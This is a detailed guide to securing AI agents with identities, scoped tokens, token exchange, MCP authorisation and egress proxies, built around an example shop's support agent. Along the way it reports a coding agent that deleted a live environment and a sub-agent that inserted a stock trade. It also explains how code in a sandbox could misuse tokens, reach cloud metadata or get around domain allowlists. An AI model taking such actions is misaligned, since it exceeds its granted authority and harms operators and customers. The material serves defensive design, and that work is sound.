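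Attestation also covers less of an agent than of an ordinary program. The model usually runs on the provider's servers, and the shop may keep the agent's instructions in a database. An employee could switch models and rewrite the instructions without changing the image hash. The shop can narrow this gap by packaging the instructions, the list of tools and the model's name inside the container image, so that changing any of them changes the hash. The shop still has to trust the provider to run the named model.

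The helper tells programs apart only by the facts it can look up. If customers' scripts run in the same container as the harness, they may match the same entry and receive the support agent's identity. This is another reason to keep the harness outside the sandbox, and the sandbox shouldn't be able to reach the helper.

The reverse problem occurs when the shop runs five copies of the harness, because all five normally get the same name. Flanagan reports that engineers at a November 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, discussed how loosely existing standards distinguish a program from a running instance of it. The shop can base permissions mostly on the program, but it needs to identify the instance to investigate a bad refund or stop one misbehaving run. The harness should therefore record a run number and a ticket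 number beside the name.

All of this depends on trusting whoever runs the platform. An administrator who can add entries to the SPIRE server can give any program the support agent's name, so the shop should restrict that right as tightly as the right to issue refunds.

### Whose identity the agent should use

An agent can act under its own identity, under its user's identity, or under a combination that records both. Anthropic considers which to use an open question and suspects that the answer may be a blend.

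Giving an agent its own identity works well for tasks that no employee starts. The support agent answers tickets at all hours, and the customers who write them have no accounts on the order database, so there is no user whose permissions it could sensibly use. It works less well when one agent serves many employees, because the agent needs enough access for all of them, and each may be able to get things through it that they couldn't open themselves. If the shop had an internal assistant that could read payroll for the accountant, a warehouse worker might learn a colleague's salary by asking it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) lists acting for many users at once as one reason identity systems designed for human accounts don't suit agents.

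Having the agent act as the user avoids that problem, because the payroll system refuses the warehouse worker's assistant just as it would refuse the warehouse worker. It also needs no new accounts and works with old software. But the agent gets all of the user's access, which is usually far more than the task needs, and nobody can tell its actions from the user's afterwards. This approach is tolerable for a short, supervised task on the user's own files when the software can't record the agent's name alongside the user's, but it is a poor choice for anything that spends money or runs unattended.

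In the combined arrangement, each request identifies both the user and the agent, and the receiving service allows only actions that both are permitted to take. Suppose Priya may refund up to $500 and read staff records, and the internal assistant may refund up to $50 and read orders. Through the assistant, Priya can refund up to $50, but she can't open staff records. The shop can disable the assistant without affecting her login. Standard access tokens can carry both identities in their delegation claims.

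Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, comes close to giving each agent its own identity. The user's credentials stay in the computer's password store, outside the virtual machine where the agent's code runs. The virtual machine gets a narrower token for each session, which Anthropic can revoke separately from the user's.

Identifying both the agent and the employee is the best default for an agent that works on an employee's behalf, but it takes more effort because every service has to understand both identities, and many older ones accept only one. It also doesn't solve a problem that Booth and colleagues raise, which is that an agent can combine records the user is allowed to see into an answer the user shouldn't have. Checking each record separately won't catch this.

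An organization can record both names without sending both to everyone. Flanagan points out that a service can verify an agent's authority for an action without learning who granted it. She worries about identifiers that would let different services link one person's activities. An agent's requests can reveal more than a browsing history because they may include what the person wants and under what conditions, such as a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview their employer doesn't know about. The shop can keep Priya's name in its own records and send the payment provider only a reference number.

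### When an agent starts sub-agents

Suppose the shop changes the support agent so that it starts a sub-agent, a second agent with its own instructions, to read each attached spreadsheet. The sub-agent needs only the spreadsheet. If it runs inside the harness's process, SPIRE's helper finds one process and issues one identity, so the refund service can't distinguish the two agents' refund proposals. If the shop gives the sub-agent its own container and entry, the refund service can refuse all the sub-agent's requests.

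A sub-agent may exist for only 20 seconds, so registering each one by hand is impractical. The shop can register "spreadsheet-reader" once and have the harness record a run number for every copy and the run that started it. An investigator can then follow the chain back to the ticket, or to the employee who gave the original instruction.

Each sub-agent should have no more authority than the agent that started it, and usually less. Otherwise an agent could get around its own limits by delegating. Engineers are drafting a standard called Transaction Tokens to carry this information from one service to the next, and NIST says one of the standard's aims is to ensure that authority shrinks each time an agent passes it on. SpruceID, a digital identity company, proposes that an agent that needs more authority send a structured request to a person or another authorised agent. The request should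 make sense to someone who hasn't seen the conversation. A person is the safer choice for refunds, because the text that misled the first agent may also mislead the second.

Checking a sub-agent's identity doesn't establish the quality of its output. Anthropic warns that a main agent may trust a sub-agent's report more than a raw web page because the report comes from within its own system, even if the sub-agent has just read that page. *Identity and Authorization* (Kolhe, 2026) cites a disclosure by the security research group Unit 42 in which a sub-agent slipped a stock trade into a routine response. An identity check wouldn't have helped if the sub-agent was genuine. The main agent's harness should handle a sub-agent's report like any other untrusted tool result.

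### From registration to retirement

An identity is only useful if somebody keeps its record current. Tech Jack Solutions recommends requiring every agent to be registered before it starts, with a record of its model, hosting environment, container image, purpose, initial permissions and the person who authorised it. Without this requirement, a company can't tell its approved agents from one that an employee set up without approval.

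The owner should be a named person with the authority to stop the agent. A team mailbox won't do, because everyone on the team can assume somebody else is reading it. Bradshaw's purchasing agent had no named sponsor and no declared limit on what it could do without approval, whereas the support agent's record includes both.

| Field | Entry for the support agent |
|---|---|
| Name | `spiffe://shop.example/support-agent` |
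| Owner | Priya Shah, support manager; the finance manager is her deputy |
| Purpose | Answer customers' tickets about their own orders |
| Acts as | Itself; each action also records the ticket and run number |
| Software | Harness version 14, with the hash of its container image |
| Model | Provider, model name and exact version |
| Runs on | The shop's two support servers |
| Tools | Look up an order, run a script in the sandbox, reply to the customer, issue a refund |
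| Acts without approval | Refunds up to $50 on the ticket's own order, within $1,000 a day in total |
| Sub-agents | Spreadsheet-reader, with no access to orders or refunds |
| Next review | In three months, or when the model, tools or owner changes |
| Retirement | Close the agent's accounts and tokens at the order database, email service and refund service |

The record describes the agent's permissions but doesn't enforce them. If someone raises the cap in the refund service to $5,000 without updating the record, the agent can pay out $5,000. The shop should generate the enforced settings from the record where possible and otherwise compare the two regularly.

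The shop should review the agent's permissions whenever the agent gets a new model or tool, because it chose them after watching the old version work. The agent can keep its name, but its record gets a new version number so that investigators can tell which model issued which refund. If the agent's purpose changes, the shop should create a new identity. An agent that pays suppliers' invoices shouldn't take over the support agent's name, since other systems may still grant that name access to customers' orders. Knight Capital's engineers made a similar mistake when they reused an old flag. When Priya leaves the company, the shop has to appoint another owner or suspend the agent.

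Companies easily forget to retire an agent's identity, because an idle agent causes no complaints. Kolhe gives the example of the breach of Drift, Salesloft's sales chat product, which compromised more than 700 organisations. Access tokens had stayed active for months after the work they served had ended. Deleting the support agent's entry from the SPIRE server stops it from getting new SVIDs, but its last one can work for up to an hour. The shop also has to separately cancel any tokens that other companies have issued. The SCIM standard can automate creating and removing accounts across systems that support it. The shop should keep the agent's record for later investigations and never reuse its name.

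In an emergency, even an hour is too long to wait, so the refund service needs its own list of blocked names, which it checks on every request. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), Okta, Cloudflare, Ericsson and others responded to a NIST consultation on securing agents by calling for unique credentials for each agent and revocation at machine speed.

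### Where the standards stand

Nobody has finished a general standard for agent identity. Booth and colleagues published their concept paper in February 2026 to help decide what NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) should demonstrate. The paper lists existing candidates for each part of the job:

- SPIFFE and SPIRE, to identify running programs.
- OpenID Connect, to authenticate users and pass on proof of who they are.
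- OAuth, to issue access tokens.
- SCIM, to create, update and remove identities.
- Next Generation Access Control, to express detailed access policies.
- Model Context Protocol, to connect agents to tools. It relies on OAuth and OpenID Connect for identity and access.

The paper leaves open the harder questions of what information an agent's identity must include and whether that information should last for one task or stay fixed. It also leaves open how an agent could convey the intent behind an action, and how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do.

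The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference talk by Galluzzo (2026), who co-wrote the paper. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (it uses "SI", for super intelligence, instead of the paper's "AI"), announces a summary of the responses, hosted on a new online resource hub. NIST now accepts feedback at any time. As of mid-November 2026, it had not yet published the draft project description, and the practical guide it eventually wants to produce was further off.

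The August post reports broad agreement among companies and identity vendors that agents need their own identifiers and credentials. Many of these vendors have an interest in that conclusion because they sell the products it calls for. But the post mostly recommends existing standards, and any security team would have recognised the failures it lists (shared passwords, permanent keys, excessive access) 20 years ago. NIST has since continued the series with Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). In September, NIST (2026) also finalised its guidelines on protecting access tokens from theft and misuse.

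Several IETF groups are working on agents. The OAuth group and a group on workload identity, WIMSE, held a joint session at the November meeting, and an exploratory session called AUDIT covered how to trace delegation between agents. Flanagan suspects that deciding when to use the new mechanisms, and what information to send through them, will be at least as hard as designing them. Individuals have also submitted proposals. In *Agent Identity Registry System*, Drake (2026) proposes a federated registry that ties each agent's identity to hardware. Anyone can submit such a draft, and publication doesn't imply IETF endorsement.

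A company can give its own agents identities now, because it controls the machines, the registry and the services that check the names. Large organisations may still find this difficult. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that the US government had no unified system for identifying AI agents across its agencies. Two companies that know each other can verify each other's agents by exchanging their trust domains' public keys.

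Agents that belong to strangers are much harder to identify. If a customer's personal agent logs in to the shop with the customer's password, the shop may not be able to tell the agent from the customer. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, is looking at ways to give such agents credentials tied to their users, but NIST describes the work as at an early stage. The first phase of NIST's own project excludes outside agents from untrusted sources. For now, the shop should give whoever uses a customer's login only the access that the customer has.

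## Issue credentials limited to the task

The refund service can use an identity to recognize which program is calling, but that program's credential may allow far more than the job requires. A scoped credential is a token limited in what it permits, where it is accepted and how long it lasts. Many agents instead work with whatever access their user has.

### The AWS outage of December 2025

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*. The Financial Times report, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, cites employees who said the company treated its AI tools as an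 extension of the engineer using them and gave the tools the same permissions as that engineer. The engineers would normally have asked a second person to approve the changes, but hadn't done so. One senior AWS employee, quoted by The Decoder, called this outage and another "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon confirmed the December outage to Reuters but disputed much of the story. In a public reply, it blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that it had received no customer inquiries about the event. It also called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", according to Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*.

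Amazon and its employees disagree about whom to blame, but they largely agree about the permissions. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". A role without the right to delete that environment would have blocked the deletion, whether the request came from Kiro, the engineer or a script. Amazon is right that the problem isn't specific to AI, but companies give engineers broad permissions partly because they trust the engineers' judgement and have colleagues review risky changes. If the employees' account is correct, Kiro had those broad permissions without a colleague reviewing what it did.

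### The parts of an access token

An access token is a credential that a program sends with its requests. An authorisation server issues the token, and the service that receives it decides whether to accept it. Many tokens are JSON Web Tokens, which are signed lists of facts called claims. Editing a claim invalidates the signature, so a thief can use a stolen token but can't add permissions to it.

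| Part | Claim | In the shop | Misuse it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | `sub` | The support agent | Acting with another account's permissions |
| Scope | `scope` | Create refunds | Using a refund token to read or delete orders |
| Audience | `aud` | The refund service | Using the token at the order database |
| Expiry | `exp` | Ten minutes from issue | Using an old copy from a log or backup |
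| Key binding | `cnf` | A hash of the harness's public key | Using a copied token without the matching private key |

These limits work only if the receiving service checks them. If the refund service doesn't check a token's audience, it will accept one that the shop issued for reading parcel labels.

Without key binding, a token is a bearer token, which works for anyone who has a copy. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, define a common way to bind one to a key:

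1. The harness creates a private key and a matching public key. When it asks for a token, it includes a short statement, called a proof, that it has signed with the private key.
2. The authorisation server puts a hash of the public key in the token.
3. For every request to the refund service, the harness signs a new proof. The proof covers the type of request, the address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token.
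4. The refund service checks that the proof is recent, that it matches the request, and that its key matches the hash in the token.

Someone who finds the token in a log can't use it, because the log doesn't contain the private key. But code running inside the client can use the key without copying it, and Fett and colleagues see no feasible defence against that at this level. They had malicious code in web pages in mind, but a script written by a model poses the same problem if it runs beside the harness. The script could also sign proofs with future dates and send them out with the token, unless the service requires each proof to include a fresh, unpredictable value.

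The proof also doesn't cover the body of the request, where the refund amount usually is, so the encrypted connection has to protect the amount. A service that doesn't support key binding will probably accept a bound token as a bearer token, so the shop should send its refund service a valid bound token without a proof and confirm that the service refuses it.

Fett and colleagues consider key binding more robust than audience limits, which they report many organisations have found too cumbersome in practice. Audience limits are still worth the effort for an agent. Hostile code that can use the harness's key can bypass key binding, but an audience limit prevents it from using a refund token at the order database.

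### Exchange the user's token for a narrower one

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) defines an extension to OAuth, the access-token standard, that lets a program trade one token for another. The new token can grant narrower access and can name both the user and the agent.

Suppose Priya receives ticket 4821, about the broken lamp, and asks the shop's internal assistant to refund $30. Her refund limit is still $500, and the assistant's is $50.

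1. When Priya logs in to the assistant, its harness receives a token that represents her. A claim called `may_act` can list the assistant as a program allowed to act for her.
2. The harness sends Priya's token to the authorisation server, along with a second token that proves the harness's own identity. It asks for permission to create refunds at the refund service and nothing else.
3. The authorisation server authenticates the harness, checks both tokens and applies the shop's policy, which allows only what both Priya and the assistant may do.
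4. The server issues a new token, and the harness sends it to the refund service.

The new token might contain these claims:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "sub": "priya@shop.example",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://shop.example/internal-assistant" },
  "aud": "https://refunds.shop.example",
  "scope": "refund:create",
  "ticket": "4821",
  "order": "77310",
  "max_refund_usd": 30,
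  "iat": 1796472000,
  "exp": 1796472600,
  "cnf": { "jkt": "(hash of the harness's public key)" }
}
```

The `iss` claim identifies the issuer, and `act` identifies the program acting for Priya. The two times are 600 seconds apart, so the token lasts ten minutes. The shop added its own claims for the ticket, order and maximum refund because a standard scope such as `refund:create` would cover every order. Code should fill them in from the ticket's record and the amount Priya approved. The refund service has to enforce them and record that it has paid ticket 4821. Otherwise the assistant could use this token to send the same $30 refund 20 times before it expires.

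If the server leaves out `act`, the token identifies only Priya to the refund service. The standard defines this as impersonation and the version that identifies both parties as delegation. The support agent acts as itself, so it needs neither and can request a token that names it as the subject, with the same limits on ticket, order and amount.

The token exchange standard leaves any narrowing of access to the authorisation server's policy, so a server with a careless policy could return a token as broad as Priya's. A request that combines several services can also grant more than the task needs because, as Jones and colleagues explain, the token covers every requested scope at every requested service. If the assistant asks for "read" and "write" at both the order database and the refund service, it is asking for four permissions, although it may need only to read orders and write refunds.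 Requesting a separate token for each service would avoid this.

The exchange also happens only once, so if the shop cancels Priya's login a minute later, the assistant's token can keep working for the remaining nine minutes unless the shop has built a way to cancel both. If the authorisation server doesn't authenticate the program requesting an exchange, anyone who steals Priya's token can exchange it for others.

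The rules for longer delegation chains are less settled. When an agent passes work to a sub-agent, the new token can list earlier actors inside the `act` claim, but under the standard, the receiving service must ignore them when it decides on access. If an untrusted program appears earlier in the chain, the refund service can't refuse the request for that reason, so the authorisation server has to make that decision at each exchange. The draft *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes the common rules that the standard lacks for preserving and checking such a chain. Another draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), proposes a consistent way to describe the actors across different types of token.

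### How the Model Context Protocol uses OAuth

When an agent reaches its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an MCP server offers the tools and an MCP client in the harness calls them. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), in its 28 July version, makes authorisation optional, so an MCP server may not check who is calling. If a server reached over the web uses authorisation, it acts as an OAuth service that accepts tokens. A local server that talks to the client through standard input and output is supposed to take its credentials from its environment instead.

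Suppose a courier company runs an MCP server with a tool for tracking parcels, and Priya connects the assistant to it. The client's first request has no token, so the server refuses it. The refusal points the client to the courier's authorisation server and should also list the scopes needed. The client then opens Priya's browser, where she logs in and consents, and the authorisation server returns a one-time code. To exchange the code for a token, the client must prove that it started the login, so a stolen code is useless by itself.

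Throughout this process, the client must include the address of the MCP server it means to use, so that the authorisation server can issue a token for that MCP server alone. The MCP server must reject any token that wasn't issued for it. If the payment provider and the courier accepted the same token, an attacker who broke into the courier's server could collect the tokens arriving there and use them to issue refunds. If each server accepted only tokens issued for it, the attacker could use the stolen tokens only to track parcels.

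The same reasoning applies when the courier's MCP server needs data from another service, such as a customs database. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the server to pass on the token it received and requires it to use a separate token issued for the customs database. The protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons. Passing tokens on can bypass limits that depend on who is calling, such as a cap on requests per minute. The customs database's logs may show the wrong program as the source of a request. And if a server forwards tokens without checking them, someone with a stolen token can use that server to extract data.

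Some developers forward tokens anyway. Apollo GraphQL documents that its MCP server checks a client's token and then, by default, passes it to the service behind the server, though a setting turns this off. Apollo explains that many companies' services need to know which user is asking so that they can keep customers' data separate. Token exchange can also meet this need, because the new token can identify the same user while having a different audience, but the company then needs an authorisation server that supports token exchange and a policy for it.

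One part of the specification makes it harder to keep tokens narrow. If a client lacks a scope, the server can refuse the request and list what is missing. The client then requests the new scope along with all the scopes it requested before, so that it keeps the permissions it still needs. This is convenient for a person at a desk, but an agent that handles 30 different jobs in a day could end up with a token that covers all of them. The shop should discard the accumulated scopes after each ticket. An unattended agent shouldn't be able to widen its own access at all, and the specification allows a client acting on its own behalf to stop instead of requesting more.

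The first request can also be too broad. If the server doesn't list the scopes it needs, the client requests every scope the server advertises. Under the Model Context Protocol guidance, developers should therefore advertise only a basic set of scopes and avoid wildcards such as "full-access". The guidance also lists relying on a token's scopes without further checks on the server as a common mistake. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* (2026) notes that agent identity, delegation, per-request authorisation and audit remain outside the specification, so server operators must provide them.

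### Where to keep the secret

However narrow a credential is, some program has to hold it. It can be in the agent's environment, in the sandbox as a short-lived token, or with a broker, which is a separate program outside the sandbox that adds the credential to approved requests.

The easiest place for a developer to put a key is the agent's environment, in a file or an environment variable, but every program there can then find it, including any hostile code the agent runs. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* warns that even read-only access to a folder of code can expose keys. It lists about a dozen places where they turn up, including `.env` files, cloud login files, package managers' settings and private key files. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the employee's cloud credentials were in a file like this.

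A short-lived token in the sandbox limits the damage without requiring changes to most programs. Claude Cowork gives its virtual machine one for each session. Hostile code can still read the token and send it elsewhere, but a thief can do only what the token allows, and only until it expires. The shop has to run a service that issues and renews the tokens. The outside service also has to support them, and some services offer only permanent keys that give access to the whole account.

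With a broker, the script sends its request without a credential. The broker checks the request against a list of permitted destinations, adds the key and forwards it. The key never enters the sandbox, and the shop can replace it and log its use in one place.

Brokers are more work than they look, mainly because of encryption. If a script opens an encrypted connection to an outside service, an ordinary proxy can't add a key to the traffic. The broker has to decrypt the traffic and encrypt it again, so the shop must install the broker's certificate in the sandbox and protect a machine that can read everything passing through it. Some programs also ignore the usual proxy settings, as Node.js's built-in `fetch` function does by default, so the shop has to redirect their connections at the network level.

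Anthropic describes a simpler alternative, a custom tool that makes the authenticated request outside the sandbox. This avoids decrypting traffic, but a developer has to write a tool for each service. The shop's refund tool already works this way, because the refund service holds the payment token.

| Where the secret is | What hostile code in the sandbox can do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's environment | Copy the key and use it until someone cancels it | Almost nothing to set up, but a leak means replacing the key everywhere |
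| Short-lived token in the sandbox | Copy the token and use it until it expires | A service to issue and renew tokens |
| Broker outside the sandbox | Send requests that the broker will approve, while the code is running | Certificates, redirected traffic and a machine whose failure stops all the agents that use it |

A broker stops hostile code from copying a key but not from using it. If the broker adds the payment key to every request bound for the payment provider, a script can refund any order without having the key. The broker's rules should therefore specify allowed operations as well as allowed destinations. Checking the amount and the order also requires inspecting each call's arguments. A broker or custom tool is worth the effort for anything in the shop that moves money. A short-lived token is enough for a script that only downloads one spreadsheet.

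### Short-lived tokens can still do damage

Security teams often replace long-lived keys with tokens that last minutes. A 90-day key is usable for 12,960 times as long as a ten-minute token. If someone copies a credential at a random point in its life, the key will work for another 45 days on average, and the token for another five minutes.

Short expiry times greatly reduce the risk from old copies of tokens in logs and backups, but they do much less against an attacker who acts immediately. Suppose a shop issues a ten-minute token that permits refunds on every order. A program that sends 67 requests a second could refund all 40,000 orders, worth $2.4 million, before the token expires. The payment provider might limit the rate, but the shop shouldn't rely on a limit it didn't set. A 90-day token that allows one refund of up to $50 on one order would be much safer.

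Renewal can cancel out the benefit of short-lived access tokens. Many authorisation servers issue a refresh token, which a program uses to get a new access token when the old one expires. If a 90-day refresh token is stored beside a ten-minute access token, a thief can take both and keep getting new access tokens for up to 90 days.

There are partial remedies for stolen refresh tokens. For clients that can't keep a secret, such as desktop apps, MCP requires the authorisation server to replace the refresh token each time it is used. If a thief and the real client both try the same token, the server can notice. Fett and colleagues require servers that support their method to bind such a client's refresh token to the client's key. Jones and colleagues expect that a token exchange will typically not produce a refresh token, although it can when the agent has to keep working after the user has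 left.

Hostile code may not need a refresh token. If it can reach the broker, or the helper that attests the harness's identity, it can keep getting new access for as long as it runs. The shop should therefore have the harness request a new token for each ticket, and have the authorisation server refuse renewal once the ticket is closed.

Very short token lifetimes also cause problems. If the authorisation server fails, every agent stops within ten minutes. Ten minutes is long enough for a refund, but an agent that spends two hours reconciling accounts may lose access halfway through unless it has a longer-lived token or a reliable way to renew one.

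### Choosing permissions automatically

Somebody still has to decide what access each task needs. Ordinary code can set the support agent's limits from the ticket, but Priya can ask the internal assistant for almost anything.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, September 2026) tested whether a small language model could choose an agent's permissions. The model reads a description of the task before work starts and predicts which of 15 permissions the task needs, such as reading a database or emailing someone outside the company. The agent gets a permission only if the model selects it and the department's role allows it. A few fixed rules then remove dangerous combinations, such as reading a database and making web requests in the same task.

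Noyan trained the model on 500 task descriptions for an invented company with six departments and tested it on another 100. Each permission scored one to three points for risk, and an agent with all 15 permissions had 31 points of exposure. Limiting agents to their department's role removed 27.9% of that exposure on average. Adding the model raised the reduction to 84.4%.

The 84.4% figure overstates the success because it counts every permission removed, including those the task needed. A system that removed everything would score 100%. In 23 of the 100 test tasks, the agent lost at least one permission it needed. The role limits added only 0.2 percentage points to what the model achieved alone, and those came from two tasks where the limits removed a permission the task needed.

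A better sign is that, of the average 4.89 points of exposure agents had when the model was used alone, only 0.53 were unnecessary. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should block needed permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks and reach an average precision of at least 0.90, meaning roughly that nine in ten of the permissions it grants are needed. No setting met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model given six examples, blocked a needed permission in only 11% of tasks but granted more unnecessary ones.

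The fixed rules made no difference while the model was working. When Noyan removed the model, the rules cut the exposure of three departments' roles by 11.5–13.6% but also blocked 6–31% of those departments' legitimate tasks.

All of the test tasks were harmless, so the evaluation doesn't show how the system would perform under attack. Noyan expects the model to grant too much if an attacker can influence the task description. An instruction hidden in a file that the agent opens later comes too late to affect which permissions the model grants. But the support agent's task description is the ticket, which a stranger wrote. A customer could word it to get the most permissions, so the shop shouldn't use this method for that agent.

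Noyan's results also suggest that finer permissions would help more than a better model. Permission to read a database caused 34% of the remaining excess, weighted by risk, because it covered both harmless and sensitive records. When Noyan replaced the model's choice with a fixed list for emails to outsiders, precision rose from 0.915 to 0.940, and the share of tasks that lost a needed permission fell from 21% to 18%.

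The shop should therefore start by splitting "read the database" into permissions such as "read this order" and "read staff records". It could then run a model like Noyan's beside the internal assistant for a few weeks, logging the requests the model would have refused but not blocking them. If the model would have blocked one in five of Priya's ordinary tasks, enforcing its decisions would soon lead her to ask for her old permissions back.

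## Restrict where the agent can connect

Even if every token in the shop is narrowly scoped, a script could send a customer's address to a stranger's website, because that website doesn't require a token. Egress control limits where a program can connect and what it can send. It would block that request, and it would have blocked the leak in Anthropic's phishing exercise.

### What a control can see on the way out

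Suppose a script asks for the page `https://track.courier.example/parcels/5519`. The request leaves in four steps, and each exposes different information:

1. The program looks up the name. It asks a DNS server, which translates names into numeric addresses, where to find `track.courier.example`. A control here sees the name and can refuse to answer, but a program that already knows the address can skip the lookup. The lookup is also an outgoing message, and a script can hide data in the name it asks about.
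2. The program connects to the address, on a numbered port. A firewall sees both numbers. It can't tell which website the program wants if a hosting company serves many from the same address.
3. The program and the server set up TLS, the encryption behind "https". The program's opening message usually includes the website's name in readable form, so a control can check it.
4. The program sends the request itself, which includes a method (GET to read, POST to submit), a path, any credentials and the content. TLS encrypts all of this, so a control has to decrypt the traffic to check any of it.

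The name in step 3 is becoming harder to see. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026) defines a way to encrypt the opening message, so that an observer can tell which hosting provider a program is contacting but not which of its websites. This improves privacy, but it also prevents firewalls from reading the website's name in passing traffic. *Encrypted Client Hello Deployment Considerations* (Campling, Vixie and colleagues, 2026) discusses the effect on threat detection and content filtering in companies and schools.

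A company can avoid this problem by making programs connect through a proxy, which requires them to name the website they are trying to reach. A program could still give a misleading name. Anthropic warns that the proxy in Claude Code, its coding agent, normally accepts the name without decrypting the traffic, so code can sometimes use an approved name to reach an unapproved website. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can check whether the request matches the name.

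### Four ways to limit connections

| Control | What it permits | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network | Nothing | Data in the script's output, which goes back to the harness | Jobs that need a download fail |
| Firewall on addresses | Any request to a listed address and port | Other websites at the same address | Addresses change, so the list goes out of date |
| Allowlist of domain names | Any request to a listed name | Misuse of anything the listed websites offer | Someone has to maintain the list |
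| Proxy that inspects requests | Requests that match a rule | Harmful requests that match a rule | Certificates, and a machine that can read all the traffic |

No network access is the best choice whenever the job allows it, and it takes almost no upkeep. The support agent's scripts only add up numbers in a spreadsheet that the harness has already fetched, so they don't need a connection.

Firewalls work well for a company's own servers, whose addresses rarely change. They also suit the many database programs that can't use a web proxy. For outside services, most teams start with a list of domain names, because it is easy to read and doesn't require decrypting traffic.

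An inspecting proxy can be much stricter, but it needs the same kind of certificate as a credential broker, and that certificate can be awkward to install. For its Claude Science app, Anthropic tells companies that inspect TLS to install their certificate in two bundles that are built differently, one for the app and one for package downloads. The extra work is easiest to justify for services that handle money or private records, or that let anyone open an account.

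### How to set up the restriction

1. Remove every route out of the sandbox.
2. List the destinations that the task needs, and the requests it will send to each.
3. Block internal addresses and the cloud metadata service, with exact exceptions for any internal service on the list.
4. Add one route back, to a proxy that enforces the list and logs its decisions.
5. Keep the proxy and its rules where code in the sandbox can't change them.

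The operating system or the network has to enforce step 1, because programs can ignore proxy settings. If there is no direct route, a program that tries to skip the proxy can't connect.

Anthropic describes several ways to restrict where an agent can connect. A container can run with no network and reach a proxy outside it through a single socket, which is a local communication channel. A virtual machine can use an equivalent channel to its host. In the cloud, the container can run in a private network with no internet gateway, behind a firewall that allows connections only to the proxy.

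"Deny by default" is also easy to get wrong. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, one setting gives commands network access and another applies the proxy's rules. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, turning on only the first gives commands unrestricted access. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a flaw, since fixed, that left the network open if the list of allowed domains was empty. An administrator might have left the list empty to block every connection. The shop should check that a forbidden connection fails before it relies on the restriction.

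Step 3 is needed because a sandbox inside the company's network may be able to reach systems that outsiders can't. On many cloud machines, a metadata service at 169.254.169.254 gives programs details of the machine, often including temporary credentials for its account. A script that reached this service could obtain these credentials even though the shop keeps its tokens out of the sandbox.

A proxy that checks only names can still let the agent reach the metadata service, because whoever controls an approved domain can point it at that service's address. The proxy should therefore look up the name, check the resulting address, and connect to that same address, since a second lookup could return a different one. OpenAI says Codex's check reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, and recommends additional controls at a lower network layer for anyone who expects hostile DNS servers.

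By default, Codex blocks an approved domain name if it resolves to any private address. Claude Code blocks names that resolve only to the machine itself or to link-local addresses, such as the metadata service's, but lets the agent use an approved name to reach the company's private network. Claude Code's rule is more convenient for developers who use internal servers, but Codex's is a better starting point for an agent that reads strangers' files.

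The rules in step 5 need as much protection as the proxy. Claude Code stops sandboxed commands from editing its settings files. Settings can also arrive with a downloaded project, so Claude Code ignores certain options set by a project, including the one that blocks every unlisted domain without asking. A developer can still add domains to the company's list unless an administrator locks it.

The restriction also has to cover every program that acts for the agent. Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands, so its list of allowed domains doesn't limit the built-in tool that fetches web pages, or MCP servers running on the same machine. *Your AI Agent Has an Unsupervised Internet Connection* recommends sending each tool server's traffic through the same proxy, with a separate list of allowed domains for each server.

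### The support agent's list

A useful rule specifies more than a domain. For example, rules for NVIDIA's OpenShell software can include the host, port, protocol, method and path, as well as which programs may connect (NVIDIA, 2026). The shop's list includes the same kind of detail.

| Program | Destination | Requests allowed | Enforced by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' scripts | None | None | No network |
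| Harness and spreadsheet-reader | Model provider | Run the model on the shop's account, with web tools off | Inspecting proxy |
| Harness | Email service | Fetch tickets and attachments, send replies | Inspecting proxy |
| Harness | Flag service | Read flag values | Inspecting proxy |
| Harness | Order database, authorisation server and refund service | Connect to one address and port for each | Firewall |
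| Refund service | Payment provider | Create refunds | Inspecting proxy, with its own list |

The harness's connection to the refund service doesn't go through the inspecting proxy, because the refund service identifies the harness by its certificate. A proxy that decrypted the connection would have to open its own connection to the service, so the harness could no longer prove its identity directly. The firewall limits what can connect, and the refund service checks the harness's identity, the token and the amount.

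The harness can't connect to the payment provider. If a bug let an attacker run code in the harness, that code would still have to go through the refund service and its daily limit, even if it had a copy of the payment token.

The shop should give each entry an owner and a reason, and delete entries that the agent no longer uses. The proxy's logs show which destinations have received no requests for a month.

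### An allowed domain grants every function it offers

The email service may use a single domain for sending replies, downloading the whole mailbox and forwarding all future mail to another address. If the shop lists only the domain, the network rule allows all three. The service still checks the harness's credential, but that doesn't help if the request carries one from somebody else's account.

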